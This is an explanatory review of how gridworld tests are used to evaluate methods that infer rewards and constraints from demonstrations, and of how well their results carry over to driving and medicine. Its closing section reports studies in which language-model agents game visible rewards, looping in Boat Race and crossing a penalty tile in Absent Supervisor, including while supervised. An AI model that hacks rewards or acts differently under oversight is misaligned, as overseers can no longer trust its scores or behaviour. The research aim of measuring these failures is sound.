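The simplest use of such a test is to find bugs. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of methods for imaging the inside of a body from electrical measurements at its surface, calls it a natural first test for a new program. On the six-path grid, for example, a method can be given the grass-lover's exact path probabilities instead of sampled runs. The observed and expected terrain counts are then equal at the true weights, so the gradient there is zero. If the program starts at those weights and changes them, it contains an error.

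A same-model test can also show that a quantity is not identifiable, and Wirgin defends the inverse crime on this ground. His example is locating a flat mirror from the wave it reflects. Even with a perfect model and no noise, a measurement at one frequency fits infinitely many positions, spaced half a wavelength apart. A second frequency can single out the true position, because the false ones shift with frequency.

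Likewise, a designer who varied the water weight on the terrain grid would see no change in the demonstrations and would know that a better model of the expert's choices could not help.

Finally, the test gives an estimate of how much data a method needs under ideal conditions. With the water closed on the six-path grid, the method estimates the difference between the grass and rock weights from the share of runs that take the grass path. The true difference is 2, and for N runs the standard error of the estimate is roughly

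1 / √(N × 0.88 × 0.12)

or 0.69 with 20 runs and 0.10 with 1,000. This treats every run as a fresh choice. A commuter who picked a route years ago and has followed it ever since could supply 20 runs that contain only one choice, and the estimate would be much less certain than the formula suggests.

### What a same-model test leaves out

A small mismatch between the test data and a method's assumptions can reveal errors that a matched test hides. The textbook chapter *Naïve Reconstructions and Inverse Crimes* demonstrates this with a program that sharpens a blurred signal. When the same blur is used to produce the data and guide the sharpening, the program recovers the original almost perfectly. When the data are instead generated with a blur 2.5% wider and a different numerical calculation, these small differences cause visible errors, even without added noise.

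Wirgin replies that a mismatched model can also make the answer wrong. If the data follow the rule y = x + 0.5x² but the program assumes y = x, then when the true x is 0.4 the program reports 0.48, an error of 20%. He concludes that anyone who wants an accurate answer should not choose a model unconnected to the data. That helps with choosing a model, but a tester wants to know how large the error becomes when the model is wrong, and in a same-model test that error is always zero.

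*EIT Reconstruction Algorithms* recommends moving on to an independent simulator, repeating the test with many samples of noise, and reporting failures as well as successes. It also warns against "tweaking", which means adjusting a program's settings while knowing what the answer should be, and suggests blind trials as a remedy. On the terrain grid, Shah and colleagues compare thresholds by counting the constraints the method infers that don't exist, which requires the true map. In a blind trial for a gridworld, one person could design the maps and experts while another chose the threshold without seeing the answers.

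Some published grids already avoid the most direct form of the inverse crime. For instance, Liu and colleagues produce their experts with a constrained planner, then test methods that assume maximum entropy behaviour. But those experts still know the whole map, plan to the end and never change their minds. A designer can script experts that know only part of the map, plan only a few steps ahead or change their minds.

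### Experts with false beliefs and temptations

Suppose an agent on the six-path grid prefers rock to grass but wrongly believes that the rock corner is closed. It takes the grass path every time, so a method that assumes the agent's beliefs are accurate infers that it prefers grass.

False beliefs affect constraint inference even more directly. If every expert believes that an open tile is forbidden, their runs look exactly as they would under a real ban. The method therefore recovers the limits that the experts think they face.

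*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) includes such errors in its model of the expert. Its agents walk around a small grid looking for somewhere to eat, and can choose a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop or either of two branches of a donut store.

Some of the agents give in to temptation because they discount future rewards hyperbolically, dividing a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd. If k is 1 and each step is a day, an agent prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which it values at only $55. But 30 days earlier it values the same payments at $3.23 and $3.44, so it plans to wait for the larger one, then changes its mind when the smaller one becomes available.

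A "naive" agent does not foresee that it will give in to temptation. It takes the shortest route to the cafe, comes to a donut store and goes in. A "sophisticated" agent knows that it would give in, so it takes a longer route that avoids the store. The method calculates the probability of each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise, given the agent's route.

In one test, the agent chose donuts on two trips and the cafe on one, reaching the cafe by the longer route. A model that did not account for temptation inferred that the agent preferred donuts and treated the cafe trip as noise. The full model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the cafe. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought so.

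In another test the noodle shop was closed, so the agent might instead have taken the longer route to get there, not knowing it was closed, and then settled for the cafe. When people wrote their own explanations, they cited false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model ranked the explanations similarly.

This is limited evidence that the method finds the right preferences. The 54% figure has a margin of error of seven points, so it is consistent with an even split. Agreement with human judges is also a weaker standard than agreement with a known answer, and Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative to human judgement as a priority. The model's possible explanations already included agents that would walk these routes, so the experiment shows that a method can recognise an error it has a description of, but an expert might make an error it has no description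 of.

### Learning how experts plan

One response is to learn the experts' errors from data instead of listing them in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), using random 14-by-14 grids with rewards or penalties on seven tiles. Moves could fail and send the agent sideways.

The experiments used 12 types of scripted expert. One was optimal, and five made systematic errors: one gave in to temptation, one took detours to avoid it, one was short-sighted, and two misjudged how reliably their moves would work. The other six were noisy versions of these. A method's score was the share of the maximum true reward that an agent would earn by planning optimally for the inferred reward.

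One version of the method used a form of soft value iteration to model an optimal expert. The others used a neural network that imitates the steps of value iteration, which can learn how an expert plans but introduces approximation errors. Two of these assumed a fixed kind of expert. Another learned the experts' planning from 7,000 grids with known rewards before inferring the rewards on 1,000 more. The last had no known rewards, so it started by planning like an optimal expert and then adjusted its planning and its estimate of the rewards together.

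The table gives the percentage of the possible reward for some of the experts.

| Expert | Exact planner, assumes optimal | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes noisy | Network, learns from known rewards | Network, learns without known rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimal** | 98.1 | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| **Short-sighted** | 87.5 | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 |
| **Overconfident** | 97.5 | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
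| **Optimal with noise** | 8.7 | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| **Overconfident with noise** | 8.7 | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| **Average of all 12** | 71.9 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

The first column shows how misleading a same-model test can be. The exact planner scored 98.1% with the optimal experts it was built for, but 8.7% when those experts became noisy.

Systematic errors did much less damage than noise, probably in part because of how the experiment measured success. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues suggest that an expert who eventually reaches the best tile reveals where it is, whatever mistakes it makes on the way. An agent can then earn nearly all the reward by going to that tile and staying there. The method could therefore score 97.5% with the overconfident expert without accurately recovering the other tiles' rewards.

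Shah, Gundotra and colleagues conclude that the loss from using an approximate planner outweighs the benefit of learning the experts' errors. The table supports this for experts without noise. But across all 12 types of expert, both learning methods did better on average than the exact planner, because its assumption failed badly for some of the noisy experts.

The learning methods also assume that the expert makes the same errors on every grid. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

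### When mistakes reveal more than perfect behaviour

An expert's errors can make its preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared rational and irrational experts in three environments, using a method that had the correct model of each expert. In all three, some types and amounts of irrationality led to better estimates of the reward than rational behaviour did. This is because a rational expert may act the same way under several rewards, while an irrational one acts differently under each.

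A change to the six-path grid shows how this can happen. Suppose the water is closed and a parcel worth 10 lies on the bottom-middle tile, just after the rock corner. For an expert that plans the whole route, the parcel outweighs any preference between grass and rock. The grass-lover takes the rock path in 99.97% of its runs, and the rock-lover does so even more often, so their demonstrations look the same.

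Now suppose the experts can see only two moves ahead, so at the start they see the grass and rock corners but not the parcel. The grass-lover takes the grass path in 88% of its runs and the rock-lover takes it in 12%, as they did before the parcel appeared. A single run now favours one type over the other by about 7 to 1.

The experts' short-sightedness separates the two types clearly, but this only helps if the method models it. If the method assumes that they can see the parcel, the preferences it infers have to account for how often they leave it behind. For the grass-lover, it infers that grass is worth 12 more than rock, when the true difference is 2. For the rock-lover, it reverses the preference, inferring that grass is worth 8 more than rock when it is really worth 2 less.

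### Experts who each know only some of the routes

Experts can also be imperfect because they know different things. Suppose a journey has two stages, each with a shortcut that saves five steps, and each step subtracts 1 from the total reward. One expert knows only the first shortcut and always takes it, while another knows only the second. The best route uses both shortcuts, but neither expert demonstrates it.

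If a maximum entropy method pools equal numbers of runs from the two experts, half of the pooled runs use each shortcut. Under the method's model, two options are equally popular only if they are equally rewarding, so it infers a hidden penalty of 5 on each shortcut, which cancels the saving. An agent that follows this reward takes both shortcuts in only a quarter of its runs. More runs by the same two experts would increase the method's confidence in the penalty.

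A shortcut that no expert knows causes an even worse error in constraint inference. If the method is given the penalty for each step, it predicts that 99.3% of runs will use the shortcut. None do, so forbidding it raises the log-likelihood by 5.0 nats per run. Even the highest threshold that Shah and colleagues tested, 2, would accept this false constraint. Raising the threshold protects against weak evidence, but here the wrong model of the expert produces strong evidence for a false constraint.

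Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, state the most reward each expert's behaviour could be losing compared with the best possible behaviour, without assuming a particular pattern of mistakes. They then keep every reward function consistent with all these limits. Adding an expert can only shrink the set, and they prove that enough varied experts can narrow it down correctly even if none of them is close to optimal.

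They also prove that a maximum entropy method can do badly on such data, even with a separate noise level for each expert. In their construction, the error of their own approach can be as small as desired while the maximum entropy method's error stays above a fixed amount. This is because fitting by likelihood tends to give high rewards to whatever experts do often, whether or not it is a good idea. Their approach also did better in their experiments on a grid and with language models.

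The approach replaces a model of mistakes with a number that someone has to supply. In the shortcut example, each expert loses 5. If the designer states a limit of 4, the method rules out the true reward. With a limit of 5, it keeps both the true reward and the one that makes the shortcuts worthless. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues recognise that their sets can include uninformative rewards, and they add rules for choosing among the rewards in a set.

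### Experts who sometimes break the limit

Most tests of constraint inference use experts that never break the rules. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues also lets researchers keep rule-breaking runs in the demonstrations. Such runs matter because the greedy search drops a candidate constraint after a single violation.

A neural method degrades more gradually, because it can give a tile a value ζ anywhere between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). On the six-path grid, with the grass and rock weights known, the predicted share of runs that cross the centre is

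4ζ / (3.09 + 4ζ)

If 20% of the demonstrations cross the water, the best fit is ζ = 0.19. If half of them do, it is 0.77. With a cutoff of 0.5, the method marks the tile as forbidden in the first case and permitted in the second. If 80% cross, that is more than the model predicts even for a fully open tile, so ζ goes to 1 and the method infers no constraint.

An agent that uses a value of 0.19 as a soft penalty will cross the water in 20% of its runs, even though that value looks like a success. The method has learned how often the experts break the rule, and the agent copies them.

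A designer can instead make the method allow for violations. Suppose it assumes that an expert ignores the rule in 10% of runs, chosen at random, and obeys it in the rest. If one run out of 20 crosses the centre, that run counts against the rule by a factor of 10. Each of the other 19 runs counts in its favour by a factor of about 2.2. The data are then about 240,000 times as likely with the rule as without it.

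This works because the method's model of why violations occur is now correct. If experts break the rule mainly when they are in a hurry, a fixed 10% violation rate is the wrong model again, and a test that scripts random violations would not reveal the problem.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from errors

Each of these cases suggests giving the method a more flexible model of the expert. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that flexibility cannot solve the problem by itself. They use "planner" to mean the procedure that turns a reward into behaviour, including any mistakes the agent makes. Their argument has four steps.

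1. Observation can reveal, at most, what an agent does in every situation. This behaviour results from a reward and a planner, and neither is directly visible.
2. Every reward can explain every pattern of behaviour, given a suitable planner. One possible planner ignores the reward and simply produces the observed behaviour. Even perfect knowledge of the behaviour therefore rules out no reward.
3. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The planner that ignores its reward, paired with a reward of zero everywhere, contains little else, so it is among the simplest explanations available.
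4. An explanation that people would find reasonable is more complicated, because it also has to specify how irrational the agent is in each situation.

They conclude that a method needs "normative assumptions" about what agents are likely to want or how rational they are. Observation alone cannot supply these.

The grass-lover's behaviour on the six-path grid has two possible explanations. It may have weights of +1 for grass and −1 for rock and usually choose the better path, or it may have the opposite weights and usually choose the worse path. Both explanations predict the grass path in 88% of runs. New maps would not distinguish them, because an agent that reverses both its preferences and its choices behaves the same way everywhere. But an assistant that tried to satisfy the second set of preferences would send the grass-lover over the rocks.

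Armstrong and Mindermann prove the second step. The third depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity, since someone could design a language in which the reasonable explanation is the shortest. They argue that the third step holds in any language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The fourth step is a conjecture, which they support by pointing out that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently and that people disagree about which choices are rational.

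One reply is that people infer each other's preferences all the time, and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but take it to mean that people already share normative assumptions. The human judges in Evans and colleagues' experiments, for example, readily assumed that someone might want to resist a donut.

Another reply is to look at how the agent makes its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want her opponent to win and judge from his confidence that he will. Her reasoning differs between the two cases, so examining it could show what she wants, provided that the observer knows what each part of it refers to.

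Shah, Gundotra and colleagues take a practical approach, adding a weak assumption and testing how much it helps. Assuming that an expert plans the same way on every grid is not enough, because the reversed explanation also satisfies that assumption. They therefore also assumed that experts are close to optimal, and built this in by training the network to plan optimally before fitting it to the data. The network earned 86.4% of the possible reward on average with this initial training, and 2.6% without it.

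The network without this start was nevertheless better at predicting behaviour. On new grids with the walls moved, it predicted 72% of the optimal expert's actions, against 64% for the version that started from optimal planning. The exact planner earned 98.1% of the reward with this expert but predicted only 26% of the expert's actions. Exact prediction is difficult because several actions are often equally good, but the results still show that a method can predict actions accurately while inferring a nearly useless reward.

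In a gridworld test, the designer settles this question by writing the expert's script, which defines the "true" weights. A different script could produce the same runs with different weights. Suppose one designer scripts an expert that prefers grass and seeks high rewards, and another scripts one that prefers rock and seeks low rewards. A maximum entropy method will receive identical data from both and infer that both prefer grass, which is the opposite of the truth for the second expert. High scores on such tests therefore depend on the designer and the method sharing an assumption about rationality, even if the experts also have false beliefs or give in to temptation.

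An expert might stay off a tile because a hard limit forbids it, because it dislikes the tile, or because its planner never considers going there. If a method allows any planner at all, the demonstrations cannot distinguish these explanations. The designer usually rules out the last explanation by scripting experts that consider every permitted move.

A designer can make the method learn the experts' flaws from their behaviour by including some tasks with known rewards, as Shah, Gundotra and colleagues did. On the terrain grid, the experts could first collect parcels of known value on plain ground with no forbidden tiles. The method would learn from these runs how noisy or short-sighted the experts are, and use this to infer their terrain preferences and limits. It would no longer have to assume that the experts are nearly optimal, only that they make the same mistakes when collecting parcels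 as when crossing grass and rock.

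## From the grid to real environments

Gridworld failures are easier to generalise to real drivers, patients or robots than gridworld successes are. A single failure is enough to refute the claim that a method works in general, but a success shows only that it works under the conditions of the test.

### When failure carries over

A failure on a small grid has few possible causes, because a program can calculate every probability exactly and the designer knows the right answer and can inspect each tile. If a method can't tell a forbidden tile from one that suits none of the experts, testing it on motorway driving won't supply the missing information.

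Leike and colleagues made a similar argument in 2017 for *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small environments for testing whether agents behave safely. They presented the grids as a minimum check, because an agent that behaves unsafely in a simple setting is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one.

The argument is weaker when the grid itself causes the failure. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) compared their method with others that infer a probability distribution over rewards, including an earlier one called AVRIL. They tested agents on 100 random eight-by-eight grids, with random movement scored as 0 and the best possible policy as 100. AVRIL's standard agent scored −22, a more cautious version of it scored 37, and their own method scored 71.

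In two larger simulators, however, AVRIL reached the expert's level with at most 3 demonstration runs on a simulated highway and 15 in a game about landing a spacecraft. It failed again on the video game Pong, where it had to learn from screen images, but did fairly well on Space Invaders.

The grids were hard because each tile had its own random reward, so learning the reward of one tile revealed nothing about its neighbours. The five demonstrations had five steps each and covered at most 25 of the 64 tiles. Landing a spacecraft is easier to learn because similar situations call for similar actions, and an agent that copies the expert closely can land without knowing the true reward.

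AVRIL's failure on the grids still showed that it was far too confident in its reward estimates. Its 90% ranges contained the true value only 52% of the time. Someone who only wanted an agent that could land the spacecraft might never notice this, but the estimates would mislead anyone trying to learn what the expert valued.

Rankings can also change between environments, so discarding the weakest method on a grid can mean discarding the best one for a robot. On Liu and colleagues' seven-by-seven grids, the method adapted from imitation learning was the only one of four whose agent did not match the expert. But with a simulated swimming robot, it earned about three times as much reward as the next best method and broke the limit least often, in 42% of runs compared with 59% to 88% for the others.

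### What success on a grid takes for granted

For a success to carry over, the real setting has to resemble the grid in the ways the method relies on. The terrain grid of Shah and colleagues meets five conditions that are often missing elsewhere:

- The features describe everything the experts care about.
- The method knows the transition rule, so it can predict where each action leads.
- The experts never break a limit.
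- The limits stay the same over time and apply equally to every expert.
- The method knows how many types of expert there are.

A method may survive the loss of one of these conditions, but its score on the grid no longer shows whether it will.

Scobee and Sastry's experiment with 16 volunteers comes close to meeting these conditions. The volunteers walked from a fixed start to a fixed goal, around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into one-foot tiles, converted each walk into a path through them, and looked only for forbidden tiles.

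The method found the obstacle in the middle of the room but missed some of its tiles, and it inferred three constraints that did not exist. A lower threshold would have added the missing tiles, possibly along with more false constraints.

The width of the human body may explain some of the invented constraints. An adult's shoulders are wider than one of these tiles, so a person walking past an obstacle must keep the centre of their body away from it. The recorded paths can therefore miss a tile beside the obstacle even though it is open floor. The scripted experts on a grid have no width, so their paths never leave this kind of gap.

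This is good evidence that the maximum entropy model describes human walking well enough to locate a large object. It is much weaker evidence about rules such as "do not drive too close in the rain", because the experiment had four advantages that such rules lack. The volunteers could not walk through the obstacle, so they were certain to obey the limit. They all had the same goal. Earlier walks across the empty floor had already shown how they moved without the obstacle. Anyone could also check the answer by looking at the floor.

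### Trained drivers on recorded roads

The highway tests in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues are far more complicated than a grid. The researchers divided HighD, a collection of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways, into 3,041 short scenes. In each scene, a program controls one car while the others follow their recorded paths. The program receives only partial information about the traffic, in the form of 76 numbers that include the car's speed and the distances to nearby vehicles.

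One test has a speed limit of 40 metres per second, or 144 km/h. Another requires a gap of at least 20 metres between cars. The table shows how often agents broke each limit after learning it from demonstrations, and how much reward they earned in runs without a violation.

| Method | Runs over the speed limit | Reward in the speed test | Runs with too small a gap | Reward in the gap test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
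| **Adapted imitation** | 14% | −19.3 | 19% | −17.0 |
| **Classifier** | 33% | −0.3 | 33% | 3.8 |
| **Maximum entropy** | 31% | 1.0 | 41% | 2.2 |
| **Bayesian** | 24% | −0.9 | 31% | 4.6 |

Three of these four methods had produced agents that behaved much like the expert on the grids, but on the highway all four broke the limits in a substantial share of runs. The adapted imitation method broke them least often, but its car frequently left the road. The reward differences between the other three methods mean little, because each average has a standard deviation of 10 or more.

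These failures don't all come from inferring the wrong limit, since an agent may know the right limit and still drive badly. All the methods had trouble with collisions, especially in the gap test. To separate the two causes, Liu and colleagues also trained an agent that knew the true limits. They compared it with the four methods and concluded that the methods could be improved considerably. When they imposed both limits at once, violation rates changed little but rewards fell sharply.

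The tests use real roads, but the drivers being imitated are still programs, and the designers chose the limits. The German roads had no speed limit. Liu and colleagues considered limits of 30 and 35 metres per second, which are closer to the legal limits in most countries. But in many scenes the recorded car was already going faster than 35 metres per second at the start, so the program would have broken the limit before making any decision.

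They chose the gap for similar reasons. The usual advice is to stay two seconds behind the car in front, which is 60 metres at the average speed in the recordings. But when they required 40 or 60 metres, even the agent that knew the limit often drove off the road to keep its distance. They settled on 20 metres, which is about two thirds of a second at that speed.

These are sensible choices for a benchmark, which needs limits that a program can learn to obey, but they mean the results cannot show whether a method would find the limits that human drivers observe. A researcher could get closer by asking people to drive in a simulator under a stated limit. The correct answer would still be known, but the behaviour would come from people instead of a trained program.

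### When experts disobey or limits differ

Real records will contain violations, so Liu and colleagues tested how much these matter. They made the experts in their simulated robot tasks take some random actions, until 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations broke the limit. As this share rose, agents trained on the demonstrations broke the limit more often and earned less reward. The classifier and the adapted imitation method were affected most. The maximum entropy method was the most robust, although it too did much worse at 80%.

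This is encouraging for records that contain accidental violations, but it says little about deliberate ones, which follow a pattern.

Limits that vary with conditions are harder still to learn, and the highway tests use the same speed limit and minimum gap in every scene. A method can learn a variable limit only if its features include whatever the limit depends on. For example, drivers might keep a gap of 30 metres in dry weather and 60 metres in rain. If the data doesn't include whether it was raining, the method could infer a minimum gap of 30 metres for all conditions, which would be too short in the rain.

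The limits can also belong to the agent instead of the road. One example is *Watch, Infer, Coordinate: Inferring Robot Partner Constraints for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), where "zero-shot" means working with a partner without having practised together. A robot in that situation can't assume that its partner's limits are the same as its own.

Real drivers also don't come in a known number of types. Shah and colleagues describe driving styles as ranging from aggressive to cautious, which is a continuous scale. Forcing such drivers into two groups could again make a compromise route look forbidden.

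### A new task at a junction

Lindner and colleagues took their convex hull method from ten-by-ten grids to a driving simulator. A car approaches a four-way junction, where it can turn left, turn right or go straight. Programs again supplied the demonstrations. Each program had its own destination and its own preferences about speed and heading, but all obeyed the same limits.

The method's features already included whether the car had crashed or left the road, along with its position, speed and heading, so the method did not have to discover which events might be dangerous. A method that began with camera images would first have to learn to recognise a crash.

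The convex hull method earned high rewards with about 200 demonstrations and was consistently safe with fewer. Part of that safety came from a fallback in which the car stood still before the junction, earning nothing, when the planner could not find a policy within the inferred limits. Waiting there is safe, but a car on a motorway has no equally safe fallback.

Methods based on inferred rewards earned a reasonable amount of reward but were often unsafe. Their cars usually avoided crashes, because crashing reduced the reward anyway, but ignored speed limits and safe gaps when obeying them would have reduced it. Violations became much more frequent when the task changed. Lindner and colleagues think this is because a penalty learned for one reward is the wrong size for another.

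The imitation method's results are the most direct evidence that success on a grid does not always carry over. On the grids, imitation matched the convex hull method exactly, even after the goals moved. At the junction, the researchers gave both methods demonstrations of only left and right turns, then rewarded going straight on. Imitation did much worse because it had stored no policy for going straight. In another test, the demonstrations came from a junction with very defensive drivers, and the agents then faced very aggressive ones. Imitation became unsafe, while the convex hull method remained safe.

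The convex hull method's ability to go straight is surprising, since no blend of left and right turns does so. It probably comes from a practical adjustment in the program, which builds the hull only from features that differ between demonstrations. If no demonstration reaches the far exit, the hull may then place no limit on reaching it. This makes the method useful for the new task, but the proof that every blend of safe policies is safe no longer covers the car's behaviour. The result depends on the far exit being harmless, which it was.

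### Limits that include the stopping distance

A car about to hit a tree has not yet broken the rule against hitting trees, but it may be too close and too fast to stop. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that constraint inference can learn to forbid all states from which failure is certain, not just the failure itself. Control engineers call this set of states a backward reachable tube.

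A safe expert never enters a state from which it can't avoid hitting the tree. Its best behaviour is therefore the same whether the rule is "do not hit the tree" or "do not get into a position where you will hit the tree", so a method can't tell from demonstrations which rule applies. If a noisy expert eventually visits every state that is still safe, the states it never visits are exactly the ones from which it could not have avoided the tree.

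On a single-lane road divided into tiles, for example, a state now consists of the car's position and its speed, measured in tiles per step. At each step, the driver chooses a new speed and the car moves that many tiles. If the brakes can reduce the speed by only 1 per step, a car travelling at speed 4 moves 3 tiles, then 2, then 1 before it stops, for a total of 6. If the tree is 6 tiles ahead or closer, the car will hit it.

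The table gives the stopping distance for three kinds of brakes. The stopping distance is also the number of positions in front of the tree from which a crash is certain.

| Speed | Brakes that remove 1 per step | Brakes that remove 2 per step | Brakes that stop the car at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **4** | 6 | 2 | 0 |

An ordinary gridworld agent moves one tile at a time and can stay where it is or turn away, so it can stand beside the water without danger. The only states from which failure is certain are then the water tiles, so a method that learns the set of doomed states, rather than the rule itself, appears to have learned the rule. Qadri and colleagues point out that agents in this literature are often agile enough that the difference doesn't show.

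Dead ends are rare on a grid, and Scobee and Sastry's procedure for deleting moves that lead into them is a small version of the same calculation.

The difference matters when someone uses the inferred limit for another vehicle. A method that learned from cars with the weakest brakes in the table would keep a car with better brakes at least 7 tiles from the tree at speed 4. That car could stop in 2 tiles, so the limit would keep it safe but make it needlessly slow.

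The reverse case can be dangerous. A limit learned from the car with better brakes permits a speed of 4 at 3 tiles from the tree, but a car with the weakest brakes is certain to crash at that speed and distance. An agent that only checks whether its next state is permitted will not avoid this state, while one that plans ahead and knows its own brakes will, because the state leads to a forbidden one.

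Qadri and colleagues also warn that a limit learned from a moderately agile vehicle can make a less agile one too cautious. That doesn't happen in this example if the less agile car plans ahead. Every position that is hopeless for the car with better brakes is also hopeless for the other car, so forbidding it doesn't remove any safe option.

They tested the theory with a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle while an outside force, such as wind, could push it off course. An agile version of the car could reverse fast enough to overcome the push, but the other could barely reverse. For each version, they trained expert programs on about 200 combinations of start and goal, then inferred a constraint with the multi-task method of Kim, Swamy and colleagues.

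They also calculated the hopeless states directly from the equations of motion. The inferred constraints resembled these states, and the less agile car had a larger forbidden region around the same obstacle. The match was imperfect, partly because the experts left some areas unexplored.

This changes what a designer should count as an invented constraint. If the score compares the inferred map with the obstacle alone, every extra hopeless state counts as a mistake. But forbidding those states is correct for the same car, and it saves a planner from rediscovering them.

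Qadri and colleagues suggest recovering the obstacle itself by learning a constraint from each of several vehicles and forbidding only the states that all the constraints share. With the two slower kinds of brakes in the table, this leaves the three positions from which even the better-braking car cannot avoid the tree, so the inferred region is still larger than the tree. Adding cars with even weaker brakes would not shrink it. The approach works best if one vehicle can stop almost at once, or if the vehicles have different strengths, such as one that brakes well and another that turns well.

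Another suggestion is to define the constraint using features that don't depend on the vehicle. A rule about touching the tree would carry over to any car, unlike a rule about positions and speeds. This again requires someone to know the right features in advance.

Liu and colleagues added random noise to their simulated robots' movements and found that the methods generally worked until the noise became large. A little noise reduced violations for two of the methods because it led them to infer stricter limits. These tests used the same level of noise for learning and acting, so they do not show what happens when the levels differ, as they might when an agent learns from one vehicle and drives another.

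### From terrain tiles to patient records

Methods that infer preferences are already used outside simulators. Bajgar and colleagues list uses of inverse reinforcement learning in robotics, Google Maps and vehicles driving through heavy traffic. These systems infer a single best estimate of a reward. They can be useful without finding people's true weights, because a suggested route can be good even if the system is wrong about why people choose it.

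Shah and colleagues suggest cancer care as a future use for their method, though all their experiments take place on the simulated terrain grid. The idea is attractive because doctors have to balance different aims while following shared guidelines, but each of the five conditions would be hard to meet.

A medical record may omit the reason for a decision, such as how frail a patient looked or what the patient wanted. The transition rule would have to give the probability of every outcome after every treatment, and nobody knows these probabilities exactly. Doctors sometimes depart from guidelines for good reasons, and a single departure would remove a rule from the method's list of candidates. Guidelines also change as new evidence appears, and they differ between patients. Nobody knows how many distinct treatment styles there are.

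The number of states is another obstacle. A patient described by just 20 yes-or-no facts can be in any of about a million states (2²⁰), while the largest terrain grid has 100. Records of 10,000 patients with ten visits each would cover at most 100,000 of these states, leaving more than 90% unvisited. The method treats every unvisited state as a possible constraint.

The threshold would keep most of them open, but it would also miss forbidden states, as on the larger grids. A practical version would need feature constraints like those of Scobee and Sastry, such as a ban on one drug for patients with poor kidney function.

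Researchers could check the inferred limits against written clinical guidelines, but a disagreement would be hard to interpret. The method might be wrong, or it might have correctly found that doctors follow a different rule from the written one.

### Grids with a hidden score

*AI Safety Gridworlds* uses grids for a different purpose. The agent acts for itself, with no expert to study. It receives a visible reward, while the designer keeps a hidden performance score that reflects what the agent was supposed to do. A large gap between the two shows that the agent earned its reward in the wrong way.

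One environment, Absent Supervisor, has a short route to the goal that crosses a penalty tile. Crossing the tile always reduces the hidden score, but it reduces the agent's reward only when a supervisor is present. Another, Boat Race, rewards an agent for entering arrow tiles around a track. The agent is supposed to complete laps, but it can also collect reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow.

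Such grids are useful even if they don't resemble the real world, because they separate the visible goal from the intended one. This lets researchers produce a failure on demand, repeat it easily and test a remedy. In a large commercial system, researchers usually discover this kind of failure after it happens and can't retrain the system to find its cause.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the nine environments into text and tested four language models. In Absent Supervisor, all four took the short route whether or not the supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28 on the visible score and 13 on the hidden one. In Boat Race, the same model repeated the back-and-forth loop, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. These are small or older models, so their scores are weak evidence of what the strongest systems of late 2026 can do.

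The prompts did not explain the goal, the rewards or the safety rules, so a low hidden score could mean that a model didn't know about a rule rather than that it had ignored one. Çağatan and Zhao checked this in Boat Race by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, so not knowing the goal had caused much of its failure. That was still well below the 48 that the Thinking version scored without being told.

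A high hidden score can be misleading too. In an environment that tests whether an agent accepts being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41, roughly the maximum. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the switch-off tile for an item to collect and walked into it. A different picture on the tile might have produced the opposite behaviour.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models directly on the visible reward. The models did badly on both scores before training, and training raised the visible score much more than the hidden one. In Boat Race, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached about 22 on the visible score but about 0 on the hidden one. Encouraging the models to explore delayed the unsafe shortcut in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it. Training helped in an environment where the visible and hidden scores were the same and the layout changed. Çağatan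 and Zhao leave it to later work to show that these failures carry over to agents that write code or use tools.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tested whether language models could work out the hidden rules from warnings that identified each dangerous step but did not explain the danger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash played three rounds of three episodes in each of five grids. After each round, the model wrote itself a list of rules for the next.

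Demonstrations don't establish whether the tiles that nobody enters are dangerous. A warning identifies a dangerous step directly, but the agent usually has to take that step to receive the warning. This is acceptable on a grid but may not be on a road or in a hospital.

The models had usually stopped triggering warnings by the final round. In a grid where pushing a box into a corner did irreversible damage, both models typically learned to take a slightly longer route that avoided the damage. Even when half of all safe steps produced a false warning, Claude's hidden score fell by only 15% on average, although it fell by 59% in Absent Supervisor.

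Unsafe behaviour didn't always trigger a warning. In Absent Supervisor, a warning appeared only when the agent crossed the punished tile while the supervisor was away, because only then did crossing reduce the hidden score more than the visible one. Gallego reports a median of zero warnings for Claude in the final round. But the reported rewards imply that in two of the three repetitions, Claude still crossed the tile in at least two of its last three episodes, mostly while the supervisor was watching.

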